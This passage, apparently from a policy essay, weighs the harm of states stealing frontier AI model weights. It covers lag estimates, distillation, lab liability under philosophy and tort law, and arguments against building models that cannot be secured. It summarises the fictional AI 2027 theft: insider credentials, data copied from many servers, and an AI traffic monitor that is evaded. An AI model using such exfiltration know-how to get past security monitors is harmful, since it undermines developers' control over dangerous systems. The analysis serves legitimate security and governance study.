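The estimates in months have a different problem, because they mostly measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The formula needs the time until the follower reaches where the leader is now, which is longer if the leader is improving faster. The analyst scaling01 calculated both lags for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. On the first measure, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. On the second, counting from the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, the analyst expected Moonshot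 to match that model after about nine months and the overall Chinese trend to reach it after 11. These forecasts rest on a preliminary score for Kimi K3 and an inferred one for Mythos Preview, so they could easily be wrong by some months. Two industry figures made similar guesses about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. According to Shen's *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?*, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI expects a match before the end of the year and Elon Musk expects one in early 2027.

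A state could also steal the weights before release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Adding those weeks would make the forward lag about 10 to 12 months. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models of their own, which lowers the figure again. A range of 6 to 12 months seems reasonable, and with the invented theft rate it gives between 0.8 and 3 months of expected early access.

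The range may soon move up. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that new American rules had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and that American labs had strengthened their defences against distillation. It gave nine months as a possible gap, on a measure that had recently shown three to six.

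### Whether copying makes theft redundant

An intelligence service might not bother to steal a model's weights if its country's companies can distil the model instead. The fullest official account of such copying is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI) have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies reached the models partly through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that get round the labs' ban on customers in China. The agencies believe distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and makes their development much faster and cheaper.

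Some details in the advisory warrant caution. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, although R1 first appeared early that year. The advisory may be referring to later updates to those models. It also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. The two models launched only 37 days apart by scaling01's count, so that data probably affected only the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

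Estimates of how much distillation helps are rough. 80,000 Hours reports that China's computing power alone would imply a lag of about 13 months, and that the Institute for Progress thinks distillation closes around half of the gap between the two countries' models. Epoch AI, more tentatively, guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold shortage of computing power severalfold but doesn't close it. These estimates still support the claim that theft adds little, because a measured lag of six or seven months already includes whatever Chinese companies have gained by copying, and theft has to be judged against that shorter lag.

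States without a serious AI industry also have a substitute for stolen weights, since they can download an open-weight model. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the closed frontier on average since January 2026. For such a state, that lag is how long it has to wait for someone to publish a comparable model.

The claim is much weaker for a model that the lab keeps for internal use, because an intruder can steal it but outsiders can't distil it. Labs have good reason to hold back the models they consider most dangerous, so theft matters most for the models that are hardest to distil.

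Copies also trail by a wide margin in hacking, one of the abilities a hostile state would most want. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall in a joint AISI and CAISI test in July 2026, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American models achieved a complete exploit, which lets an attacker run code of its choice on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved none. Yet Chris McGuire says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the same assessment put Kimi K3 only about six months behind in hacking. Both findings could be true if models are improving fast enough to go from no complete exploits to succeeding in about half the tasks within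 six months. A state that stole a top model would then gain a very large but short advantage.

Free models may also become a poorer substitute for stolen ones. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models, that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest flagship, and that China's commerce ministry had drafted an export ban on AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. These steps probably make little difference to the Chinese state, because Chinese companies could still build versions with the full abilities. But Russia and North Korea would have to wait longer for a comparable free model, so they would gain more from a theft.

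Efforts to slow China down have the same effect. If export controls and a crackdown on distillation pushed the lag from six months to the 13 months that computing power alone implies, expected early access in the worked example would rise from 0.8 months to 3.4. To bring it back to 0.8, the lab would have to cut the monthly theft rate from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. A state that could no longer copy models cheaply would also have more reason to try to steal them. The controls also delay when the state would have the model without theft, so this doesn't make them a mistake, but a government that imposes them while leaving weights poorly protected makes each theft more valuable.

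If a model is already on sale and useful mainly for ordinary work, stealing it adds only modestly to what China would soon have anyway. Stealing an unreleased model with exceptional hacking or research ability would add more, and that is the kind of model a state would be most likely to spend years trying to steal.

### Whether it matters which state steals

Anthropic thinks it matters a great deal who has the best models, and in a paper on American leadership in AI it argues for keeping the United States ahead of China. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models* summarises Anthropic's fear that authoritarian governments would use frontier AI for repression and for military advantage over democracies. On this view, the harm from a month of early access depends on which state gets it. A police force that answers to independent courts and a free press will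 find it harder to use a model against the government's critics than one that answers only to the ruling party.

Anthropic's commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors doesn't show that it is wrong about repression. A more serious difficulty is that the Chinese government will probably have a comparable model within a year even without theft. The theft would then add only the harm the government does by having the model months earlier. That harm might be small, since an older model may be good enough to read private messages. The argument that theft adds serious harm is stronger where a few months could be decisive, as they might be in a military crisis or if the stolen model greatly sped up AI research.

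A second worry is that theft by any state, democratic or authoritarian, could leave a lab less time for safety testing. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab is nine months ahead and plans to spend four of them on safety testing. If a competitor steals the model, the lab loses the lead that gave it time for the testing. Amodei is concerned with China, but a company in a friendly democracy could put the lab under similar pressure if its government gave it the stolen model.

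This worry doesn't extend to a state with no frontier lab, which could use a stolen model without entering the race. It also applies only if the leader knows about or suspects the theft, because a secret theft changes nobody's plans until the results show. Qian argues that Americans fear China overtaking them more than the measured lag warrants, and reports that nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Given that fear, an unproven report of a theft could speed up the race almost as much as a real theft.

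There is also a case that some thefts would do good. If one country had sole control of the most capable AI, it might be able to coerce every other country, and a second holder would make that harder. People who distrust the United States have an obvious reason to find this argument attractive, and Americans who worry about what their own government would do with such power might too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on the closely related question of whether broad diffusion of research know-how is better than control, which they call "highly contested".

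Theft is a poor way to check a dominant country's power. It gives the model to whichever state has the best spies, and leaves most other countries exposed to two powers instead of one. A thief with a small fraction of the leader's chips might not be much of a counterweight either. A copy that the dominant country doesn't know about cannot deter it, and revealing the copy invites retaliation. If China would match the model in six to 12 months anyway, American dominance would be brief and theft would do little to check it. If matching it would take several years, a second holder could matter much more, but the thief would also have years to misuse the model before anyone else could match it.

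## Who is responsible for what a thief does with a stolen model

If a state steals a model and uses it to black out a foreign city, the state is to blame. Whether the lab is also to blame for training the model and failing to secure it depends on how much difference an intervening agent makes. The state is an intervening agent because its free and deliberate acts, the theft and the attack, came between the lab's conduct and the harm. Philosophers and judges disagree about whether such acts clear the people whose conduct made them possible.

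### The argument that the thief's act clears the lab

In his 1981 article "Are There Any Absolute Rights?", reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth imagines terrorists who threaten to destroy a city with a nuclear bomb unless a man called Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, so he has to explain why Abrams would not then be responsible for thousands of deaths. He rejects the reply that Abrams merely lets those people die, because people also have a duty to save a life when they can do so without a comparable loss, for instance by throwing a rope to a drowning man.

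Gewirth relies instead on what he calls the principle of the intervening action, which Pomona College's teaching notes *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) discuss. Suppose that something A does, or fails to do, leads to a harm only because B acts in between. A is not morally responsible for the harm if B knows the relevant facts and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth's reasons are that B's act is the more direct cause and that, unlike A's, it is sufficient for the harm as it actually happened. He says that, by the same principle, Martin Luther King Jr. was not responsible for the riots and deaths that followed his marches, because it was his opponents who intervened. If A is the lab and B is the state, the principle implies that the lab is not morally responsible for the harm the state does with the stolen model.

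Gewirth cites H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who defended a similar view of causation in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette in bracken, and as the flames are dying out a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, which starts a forest fire. Hart and Honoré think the second man caused the fire. On their account, a free, deliberate and informed act intended to cause harm normally breaks the causal link between that harm and whatever came before the act. This rule clears fewer people than Gewirth's principle does. If a state removed a stolen model's safeguards and the model then did damage the state had not intended, Gewirth would clear the lab as long as the state had been reckless, but Hart and Honoré's rule would not apply.

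The argument has some force, because without such a limit a blackmailer could make anybody responsible for a massacre just by threatening to commit one. It also seems right that a lab which loses a model has not done what the attacking state has done.

### Why a foreseen theft may not excuse

Neither Abrams nor King gave the wrongdoers the means to do harm. The terrorists have their bomb whatever Abrams does. A state that steals a model gets the means from the lab, so its decision to attack is enough to cause the harm only because the lab built the model. The principle is therefore much more persuasive in Gewirth's own examples than when a model is stolen.

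A second set of notes from Pomona College raises the broader objection that the principle applies to every action, including those that affect nobody's rights. If the terrorists would spare the city if Abrams tied his shoelaces, and he refused, the principle would hold only the terrorists responsible, which is hard to believe. Gewirth does want Abrams and the authorities to negotiate, search for the terrorists and try to stop them. So a lab that accepted the principle would still have good reason to protect its weights.

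The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, in "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985), denied that another person's free act is enough, by itself, to relieve someone of responsibility. A man who tells a gangster where a witness is hiding, and expects the gangster to kill her, shares responsibility for the murder even though the gangster acts freely. The informer wanted or at least accepted the killing, while the lab wants nobody to steal its model, but carelessness can also make someone responsible. If a night watchman hired to protect a warehouse sleeps through a burglary, he can't excuse himself by pointing out that the burglar acted freely, because his job was to deal with people who might choose to steal.

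Hart and Honoré allowed for cases like this. They recognised that someone can be liable for giving another person the opportunity to do wrong, even if only the wrongdoer, strictly speaking, causes the harm. This makes it useful to separate three relations to a harm:

- A lab *causes* a harm if, for example, its own staff use the model to attack a power grid.
- It *enables* a harm if it supplies the means, or removes an obstacle, and someone else does the damage.
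- It *fails to prevent* a harm if it could have stopped a danger that it had no part in creating.

A lab that loses a model to a thief enables the harm the thief does with it, though unintentionally, since the weights wouldn't exist if the lab hadn't trained them. The lab is like someone who leaves a loaded gun on a park bench. A government that could have protected the lab and didn't is more like someone who walks past a stranger's gun, because it only failed to prevent the harm. How much blame the lab deserves depends on what it knew and what else it could have done.

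### What courts have decided

In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a thief's act as an excuse. A driver had left his employer's truck in a public alley with the key in the switch, so that a garage attendant could take it in for the night. Within two hours, an unknown person drove it off and carelessly ran over the plaintiff. A local ordinance required drivers to lock unattended vehicles. The trial judge had followed the appeals court's own 1916 ruling, which held on similar facts that a third person's wrongful act broke the causal link.

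The appeals court overruled it. The judges thought that the ordinance was meant to protect people in the streets, and that leaving the truck unlocked was careless precisely because a third person might misuse it. When someone did misuse it, that was "not an intelligible reason for excusing the defendant". It made no difference that the person who took the truck was probably a criminal. The court had also applied this reasoning to deliberate wrongs, in a case where an employment agency recommended a servant without doing the reference check that a statute required, and the servant robbed the employer.

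*Ross* does not settle the matter for labs. The court said that without an ordinance, leaving a car unlocked might be negligent in some circumstances and not in others. Other courts disagreed with the decision, and in 1957 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, noted that rulings on such cases conflicted. The D.C. Circuit itself also set limits on liability. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company* (1955), somebody stole a truck from a company's car park in Washington and, apparently many hours later, crashed it south of Petersburg, Virginia. The judges held that any carelessness by the car park's owner was too remote from the crash in time, place and circumstances. In *Colonial Parking, Inc. v. Morley* (1968), the thief crashed 32 hours after the theft but only 12 blocks from the car park, and the same court placed the case between *Ross* and *Casey*.

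A state may not use a stolen model until months after the theft, so a lab would probably rely on *Casey*. The comparison is weak because a stolen truck is likely to be most dangerous while the thief is escaping, whereas a copied model is just as capable on the other side of the world. The theft matters less over time because the state may catch up by itself. The time the state would have needed to catch up is therefore a better guide than distance to when the lab's carelessness has become too remote a cause of the harm.

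British judges have taken a more cautious approach. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), seven young offenders escaped at night from an island in Poole Harbour after the officers in charge of them had gone to bed. They took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Home Office could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care. Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought a defendant should be liable for harm done by a third party only if the third party's act was very likely, not merely foreseeable. Under his test, a lab might avoid liability by showing that theft of its model was possible but improbable, even if the possible harm was enormous. The officers also had control over the offenders, which a lab does not have over a foreign state.

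In *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987), the House of Lords held that the retailer Littlewoods was not liable when vandals started a fire in its empty cinema in Scotland and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. Littlewoods had not known about earlier attempts to light fires there. Lord Goff said there was no general duty to stop strangers from doing harm, but he allowed exceptions. One covers an owner who keeps something dangerous that others can foreseeably set off, such as fireworks in an unlocked shed. A lab with a powerful model looks more like the owner of the fireworks than like Littlewoods, because it knows that states want the model, and its leaders may have warned in public about what it could do.

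These cases are about negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a person has to pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The courts held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself, because people who bring something dangerous onto their land keep it there at their own risk. Later judges made an exception for the acts of strangers. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, and the man in control of the building did not have to pay for the flood damage on a lower floor.

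The exception for a stranger's act seems to fit a lab whose model foreign spies have stolen, but owners can't rely on it if they should have foreseen the act and guarded against it. American law can be even harsher on owners. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide their theft. The Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable. A stolen model differs importantly because the thief uses it elsewhere, but the case shows that a deliberate crime doesn't always defeat strict liability.

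### Whether a state is a thief or an irresistible force

The thieves in these cases were ordinary people, and the owners could have stopped them with a lock or a guard. A lab might say that a foreign intelligence service is more like an earthquake, which nobody expects a company to prevent. American nuclear regulation gives this reply some support, since it does not require operators to design nuclear power plants to withstand attacks by a foreign government, because national defence is the government's job.

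The comparison has two problems. First, a public body licenses a nuclear plant and so accepts, on the public's behalf, the danger that the operator needn't guard against, whereas a lab that trains a model without such a licence makes that decision itself. Second, a lab that can't resist a state can still decline to build the model, just as a company that can't stop an earthquake can decline to store poison on a known fault. A lab that knows a determined state will probably defeat its security has reason to expect the theft, which weakens the excuse that it couldn't resist. That excuse is stronger for a lab that had good reason to think its security was adequate and lost the model to a method of attack that nobody had foreseen.

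Labs can also resist many state operations. Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly at or just below SL3, could lose their weights to a routine operation that a lab at SL4 would probably have stopped. It would not be enough for the lab to show that the same state could have mounted a top-priority operation, because the state might have given up if the routine one had failed. The lab's carelessness made no difference only if the state would have mounted the larger operation and succeeded. Victims would find it hard to prove what the state would have done, because the lab and the intelligence service would hold most of the evidence.

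A lab can foresee that a foreign intelligence service may try to steal its model, though such a service is sometimes too powerful to stop. That power can excuse a lab whose good defences failed, but it is a much weaker excuse for a lab that defended its model poorly or chose to build one that no available defence could protect.

### How much care a lab owes

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was on board, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for reasonable care, now known as the Hand formula. People owe a precaution if its cost is less than the amount by which it reduces the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss:

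cost of the precaution < (probability without it − probability with it) × loss

In a hypothetical case, a lab's model has a 20 per cent chance of being stolen, and the theft would do $50 billion of damage. The lab can cut the chance to 10 per cent for $1 billion. That precaution would prevent $5 billion of damage on average, which is more than it costs, so under the formula the lab has a duty to take it. Unlike Lord Reid's test, the formula doesn't require a court to find that theft was very likely, because even a small chance of a huge loss can justify heavy spending.

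The formula gives a strange result if the thief is very skilled. Suppose the same $1 billion would cut the chance only from 20 to 19 per cent. The average saving falls to $500 million, so the lab no longer owes the precaution, though the danger is just as great. The lab could still remove the whole danger, an average loss of $10 billion, by not training the model. In principle the formula could cover that option too, by counting the model's lost benefits as the cost of not training it.

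American courts rarely ask whether a lab should have built a model at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares this to a road accident. A court will ask whether the driver of a large car was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or had a good enough reason for the trip. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer law review article, Weil adds that not building an AI system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution under current law. A court hearing a negligence claim would therefore probably examine the lab's locks, logs and staff checks, and ignore the more serious complaint that the lab should not have built a model it couldn't protect.

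### When the loss is more than the lab could pay

Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to AI systems that their makers cannot reliably predict or control, as American law already does to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. The maker of a dangerous model would then have to count the harm the model might do as a cost of building it. But no company can pay more than it has. In the example above, a lab that could pay only $8 billion would save $800 million on average by cutting the chance of theft from 20 to 10 per cent. The precaution costs $1 billion, so the lab would lose money by taking it, although it would save the public $5 billion on average.

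A lab that could not pay for all the harm from a theft can have a stronger incentive to be careful under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of theft from 20 to 10 per cent. Under strict liability the lab pays after any theft, so the precaution lowers its expected bill by 10 per cent of what it could pay. Under negligence it pays only if it skipped the precaution, so taking the precaution lowers its expected bill by 20 per cent of that amount.

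| Most the lab could pay | Average saving under strict liability | Average saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| $8 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $4 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |

A lab that could pay $8 billion would buy the precaution under a negligence rule but not under strict liability. This assumes that a court would find the lab careless and blame the theft on the missing precaution, which is optimistic when the thief is a state and the evidence is secret. Strict liability has the advantage that even a careful lab would expect to pay for the thefts that succeed, so it would have a financial reason to consider whether the model was worth building at all.

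No lab in the table could pay for the catastrophes that worry Weil most. He points out that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or two. He proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If a system did modest harm in a way that revealed a danger of catastrophe, the company would pay for both the harm and the risk it had taken. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that he wants companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. He admits that current law does not allow this. It reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harms that never happened.

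The remedy also depends on near misses, or "warning shots". Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the most that a company could insure. If there were only ten, the damages would probably not deter companies from taking the most extreme risks, a warning he repeats in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. Relying on near misses is a particular problem when a state steals the model, because the state will usually hide both the theft and its use of the model. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a stolen model was used, and can't sue the lab that made it without knowing which model it was.

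A third part of Weil's proposal suits theft better. He would require companies to carry liability insurance from before training begins, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer would have to judge a lab's security in advance rather than wait for a near miss, and it might refuse to cover a lab that could not keep out a state. But insurers often exclude war and the gravest state-backed cyberattacks, and a policy with that exclusion would not cover theft by a state.

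Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of Weil's critics, gives a qualified defence of negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks it takes better account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. He also warns that any kind of liability can discourage labs from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models. The same incentive would apply to theft, because a lab that searches hard for intruders may find the evidence that victims need to sue it, when by not looking it could truthfully say that it knew of no theft. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and that government or independent experts need the power to check labs beforehand. This argument is stronger for stolen weights than for most other risks, because theft by a state is likely to be secret.

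### Whether responsibility comes in portions

The lab and the state can both be responsible for the same attack. This does not mean we can divide the responsibility between them, with perhaps 80 per cent for the state and 20 per cent for the lab, although lawyers do divide the cost of compensation. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause, such as the deaths of 100 or more people. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost in proportion to their contributions. The paper's summary includes a special rule for developers that publish a model's weights but none for developers whose weights are stolen, so a court would still have to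 decide whether a lab "caused" what the thief did.

It makes more sense to judge each party by what it did, what it knew and what it could have done instead, rather than to divide a fixed amount of blame among them. A lab judged this way is equally to blame however many thieves there are. Suppose that five states, instead of one, steal the same poorly guarded model and use it together in a single attack. If the blame were divided equally, the lab's share would fall from a half to a sixth, although it had been just as careless and more thieves had got in.

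This view does not require treating a careless lab as harshly as a murderous state. Two parties can be responsible to different degrees without dividing a fixed amount of blame between them. A state that sets out to kill people deserves far more blame than a lab that failed to secure its model, but the state's guilt does not reduce the lab's.

A harder objection is that responsibility could spread without limit if it isn't divided into shares. The chipmaker, the investors and the paying customers also helped to make the model possible, and if each could be responsible for the whole attack, the word would lose most of its meaning. The limit has to come from what each of them knew and controlled. A customer who pays $20 a month has no say over how the lab stores its weights, while an investor who sits on the board, reads the security reviews and votes for an early training run has a lot. People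 will dispute the cases in between, but percentages would not settle those disputes, because someone would still have to decide who gets one.

If a lab gave its weights to a competent government agency to guard, and an agency employee sold them, most people would blame the lab less than if it had kept them on a badly protected server. The lab would deserve less blame because it had taken better care, although the involvement of another party may seem to be the reason. That would be true even if nobody ever caught the employee.

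The claim is weakest when somebody has to pay for the harm. Sovereign immunity generally protects governments from lawsuits, as Weil notes, so the victims of a stolen model probably couldn't collect anything from the state that used it. If the lab had to pay all the damages, it could fairly complain that it was also paying for the state's crime. The court in *Ross* answered a similar complaint by saying that it is fairer to put the loss on whoever created the risk than on an innocent victim. That is a good reason to make the lab pay first, but it doesn't make the lab as guilty as the thief.

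## The argument that an unsecured model should not be built

Three arguments support the view that a lab should not train a dangerous model it can't secure against theft. The containment argument rests on the size of the danger, the self-defeat argument on the lab's own reasons for building the model, and the consent argument on the rights of the people a theft would put at risk.

### The containment argument

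1. Nobody may create something that could cause a catastrophe in a thief's hands unless they can keep it from thieves.
2. A powerful enough model could cause a catastrophe in the hands of a state that stole it.
3. The lab cannot keep the model from such a state.
4. So the lab may not create the model.

The third premise is true for now if the state makes the theft a top priority. The second is true only of some models, since a state that gets a slightly better office assistant a few months early won't cause a catastrophe with it.

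The first premise is the controversial one, because it doesn't let the model's benefits outweigh the danger. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a reason to treat catastrophes differently from ordinary risks. Minimising the expected number of deaths is a sensible policy for seat belts, because road accidents are so common that chance evens out. If the calculation predicts 300 deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 without, about 100 more people really will die each year if belts aren't compulsory. Chance can't even out in this way for nuclear wars, because the world won't go through a long series of them.

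Hansson's point removes one reason for simply weighing expected benefits against expected harm, but it doesn't show that the danger must always take priority. Supporters of the premise can add that a lab couldn't make up for its mistake in the usual ways, because nobody can recall copied weights and no lab could pay for a catastrophe.

### The self-defeat argument

1. The lab builds the model so that a careful developer, and not a government it fears, holds the most capable AI.
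2. If the lab builds the model without securing it, that government will steal it.
3. Once the government has the model, the careful developer has lost its lead.
4. So building without security defeats the lab's own purpose.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that without secure weights, "we're just building AGI for the CCP". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because China could use it to build even better models and wipe out any American lead. He thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making such systems safe, but one to two months would leave none.

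Aschenbrenner wants a crash security programme with the government's help, but he doesn't ask labs to stop building. He quotes an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights from a lab that had done everything a private company can. If the programme isn't ready in time, he says, the choice will be between pressing ahead, which would hand the model to China, and waiting, which would risk losing the lead. He doesn't say which he would choose.

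The third premise is weaker than it looks, because the lab keeps its own copy and still has more chips, so the theft only produces a tie. Aschenbrenner replies that a tie might be enough for China to win, because it may be able to build power plants and data centres faster and may take fewer precautions. A lab that doubts this reply still can't consistently claim both that its lead matters enough to justify building a dangerous model and that losing that lead to a thief would matter little.

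How long the argument would have a lab wait depends on the size of the lead and the chance of theft. Suppose that the lab is T months ahead, that there is a probability p that a state will steal an unsecured model as soon as it exists, and that a lab which waits w months to secure its model makes no other progress. Building now gives an average lead of (1 − p)T months, while waiting gives a lead of T − w. Waiting therefore preserves more of the lead only if:

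w < pT

Suppose the lab has a nine-month lead and faces a 40 per cent chance of theft. It should then wait if it can secure the model in less than 3.6 months. Even if theft were certain, it should wait no more than nine months. By this reasoning, the self-defeat argument supports short delays for security, but not a wait of two years or more for SL5.

Aschenbrenner could object that the formula treats a theft as merely the loss of a lead. He expects it to start a race in which neither side could spare the time for precautions, and he thinks Russia, Iran and North Korea might steal the model too. If he is right, a longer wait is worthwhile, but the case for waiting then depends on the size of the danger, which makes it much closer to the containment argument.

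### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known description of such a theft is the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which an American lab, OpenBrain, is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal the weights, but perhaps only once, so it must decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one.

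"AI 2027" describes a fictional scenario in which China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the US company OpenBrain's research on better methods. OpenBrain has kept the model in-house because of its dangers. The thieves use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers, copy roughly 4 per cent of a three-terabyte file from each, and finish within two hours. An AI system that monitors traffic notices the transfer too late. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. The US president also authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese company DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

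AI 2027 describes itself as a forecast rather than a recommendation, so it can't show that OpenBrain was wrong to build Agent-2. It supports the second premise of the self-defeat argument, that the feared government will steal the model, only as far as its writers' judgement is good. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but warn that their forecast is much less certain after 2026. They were roughly right about security, since the leading real labs were reportedly at or just below SL3 at the end of 2026.

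The theft also depends on a weakness that a lab could fix. OpenBrain's data centre can send out around 100 gigabytes a second, which lets the thieves hide their transfer in normal traffic. A tight limit on outgoing data would stretch the theft from hours to weeks. As a warning, the story gives a lab more reason to install such a limit than to give up on security.

### The consent argument

1. Everyone has a right not to have other people put them at risk, unless something overrides it.
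2. What can override it is a fair system of risk-taking that also works to the advantage of the person at risk.
3. A lab that builds an unsecured model puts people at risk who never agreed to it and who don't get a fair share of the benefits.
4. So the lab may not build the model.

The first two premises come from Hansson, who reaches the second by rejecting simpler rules. A rule that allows any risk outweighed by its total benefit would let a company endanger one person to enrich another. A rule that allows a risk only if it benefits the person who bears it would ban driving, since a stranger's car trip does not benefit the pedestrians it endangers. Requiring everyone's actual consent would let each person veto everyone else's driving and coal fires, and create what he calls "a society of stalemates".

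Hansson therefore looks at the whole exchange of risks and benefits. I may drive past your house because you may drive past mine. You may live near a factory whose product you never use, while someone else lives near a factory whose product you do use. He adds that the exchange must be fair, because otherwise the principle would permit a society in which one class did all the dangerous work and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

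The risk of theft fits badly into such an exchange. Only a few companies can train frontier models, so the people at risk can't impose a similar risk in return. Some of them are also excluded from the benefits. Suppose China steals an American model and uses it to monitor dissidents. A dissident in Beijing bears part of the risk the lab created, but American labs don't accept customers in China. She may benefit indirectly if the model helps researchers find a new medicine, but it is hard to call that a fair share when she might go to prison because of the same model.

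An elected government could accept some of the risk on its citizens' behalf, for instance by licensing the training run. This would answer part of the argument for those citizens, but the American government can't accept risk on behalf of people in Taiwan or Kenya. A lab could also try to make the exchange fairer by sharing its profits and products more widely. The argument is therefore an objection to building on present terms, and it leaves open whether a lab could offer better ones.

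Better security helps here too, but in a different way than in the containment argument. It can reduce the risk until ordinary benefits are enough to justify the risk, although it doesn't obtain anyone's consent. Hansson's approach also requires the lab to give reasons for exposing each group of people to the danger, so showing that the model does more good than harm overall isn't enough.

### Securing first or not building at all

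"Secure first, then build" and "do not build" both tell a lab that can't yet secure its model not to build it, but they differ over what would allow the lab to start. Under "secure first", a lab that reached SL5 in 2029 could then begin training. The containment and self-defeat arguments support only this rule, because better security makes one of their premises false. Aschenbrenner's position is close to "secure first", although he would keep training while the security programme catches up. Anthropic's safety policy once contained a similar promise.

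People who want frontier training stopped usually have reasons other than theft. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever owned it, so even perfect security would not meet their objection. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The second condition resembles the consent argument, but neither mentions theft. Few people seem to think that the risk of theft alone justifies a permanent ban.

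"Secure first" gives a lab a reason to invest in security, since it can't train its next model otherwise. But its supporters may overlook a drawback. The forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security good enough to stop a state would greatly slow research on making AI safe as well as on making it more capable. The rule would slow safety research less if it applied only to the most dangerous models, because safety researchers could go on working with the others.

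The rule is also easy to abuse, because a lab that stands to earn billions once its model is secure has a strong motive to conclude that it is.

### What high-containment biology permits

Biologists already work with organisms that could cause a catastrophe if they escaped. They grade laboratories from biosafety level 1 to level 4 and match the precautions to the organism. In 2011 it emerged that teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, and when they ended it, they said that nobody should restart the work in a country that had not yet decided what conditions to impose.

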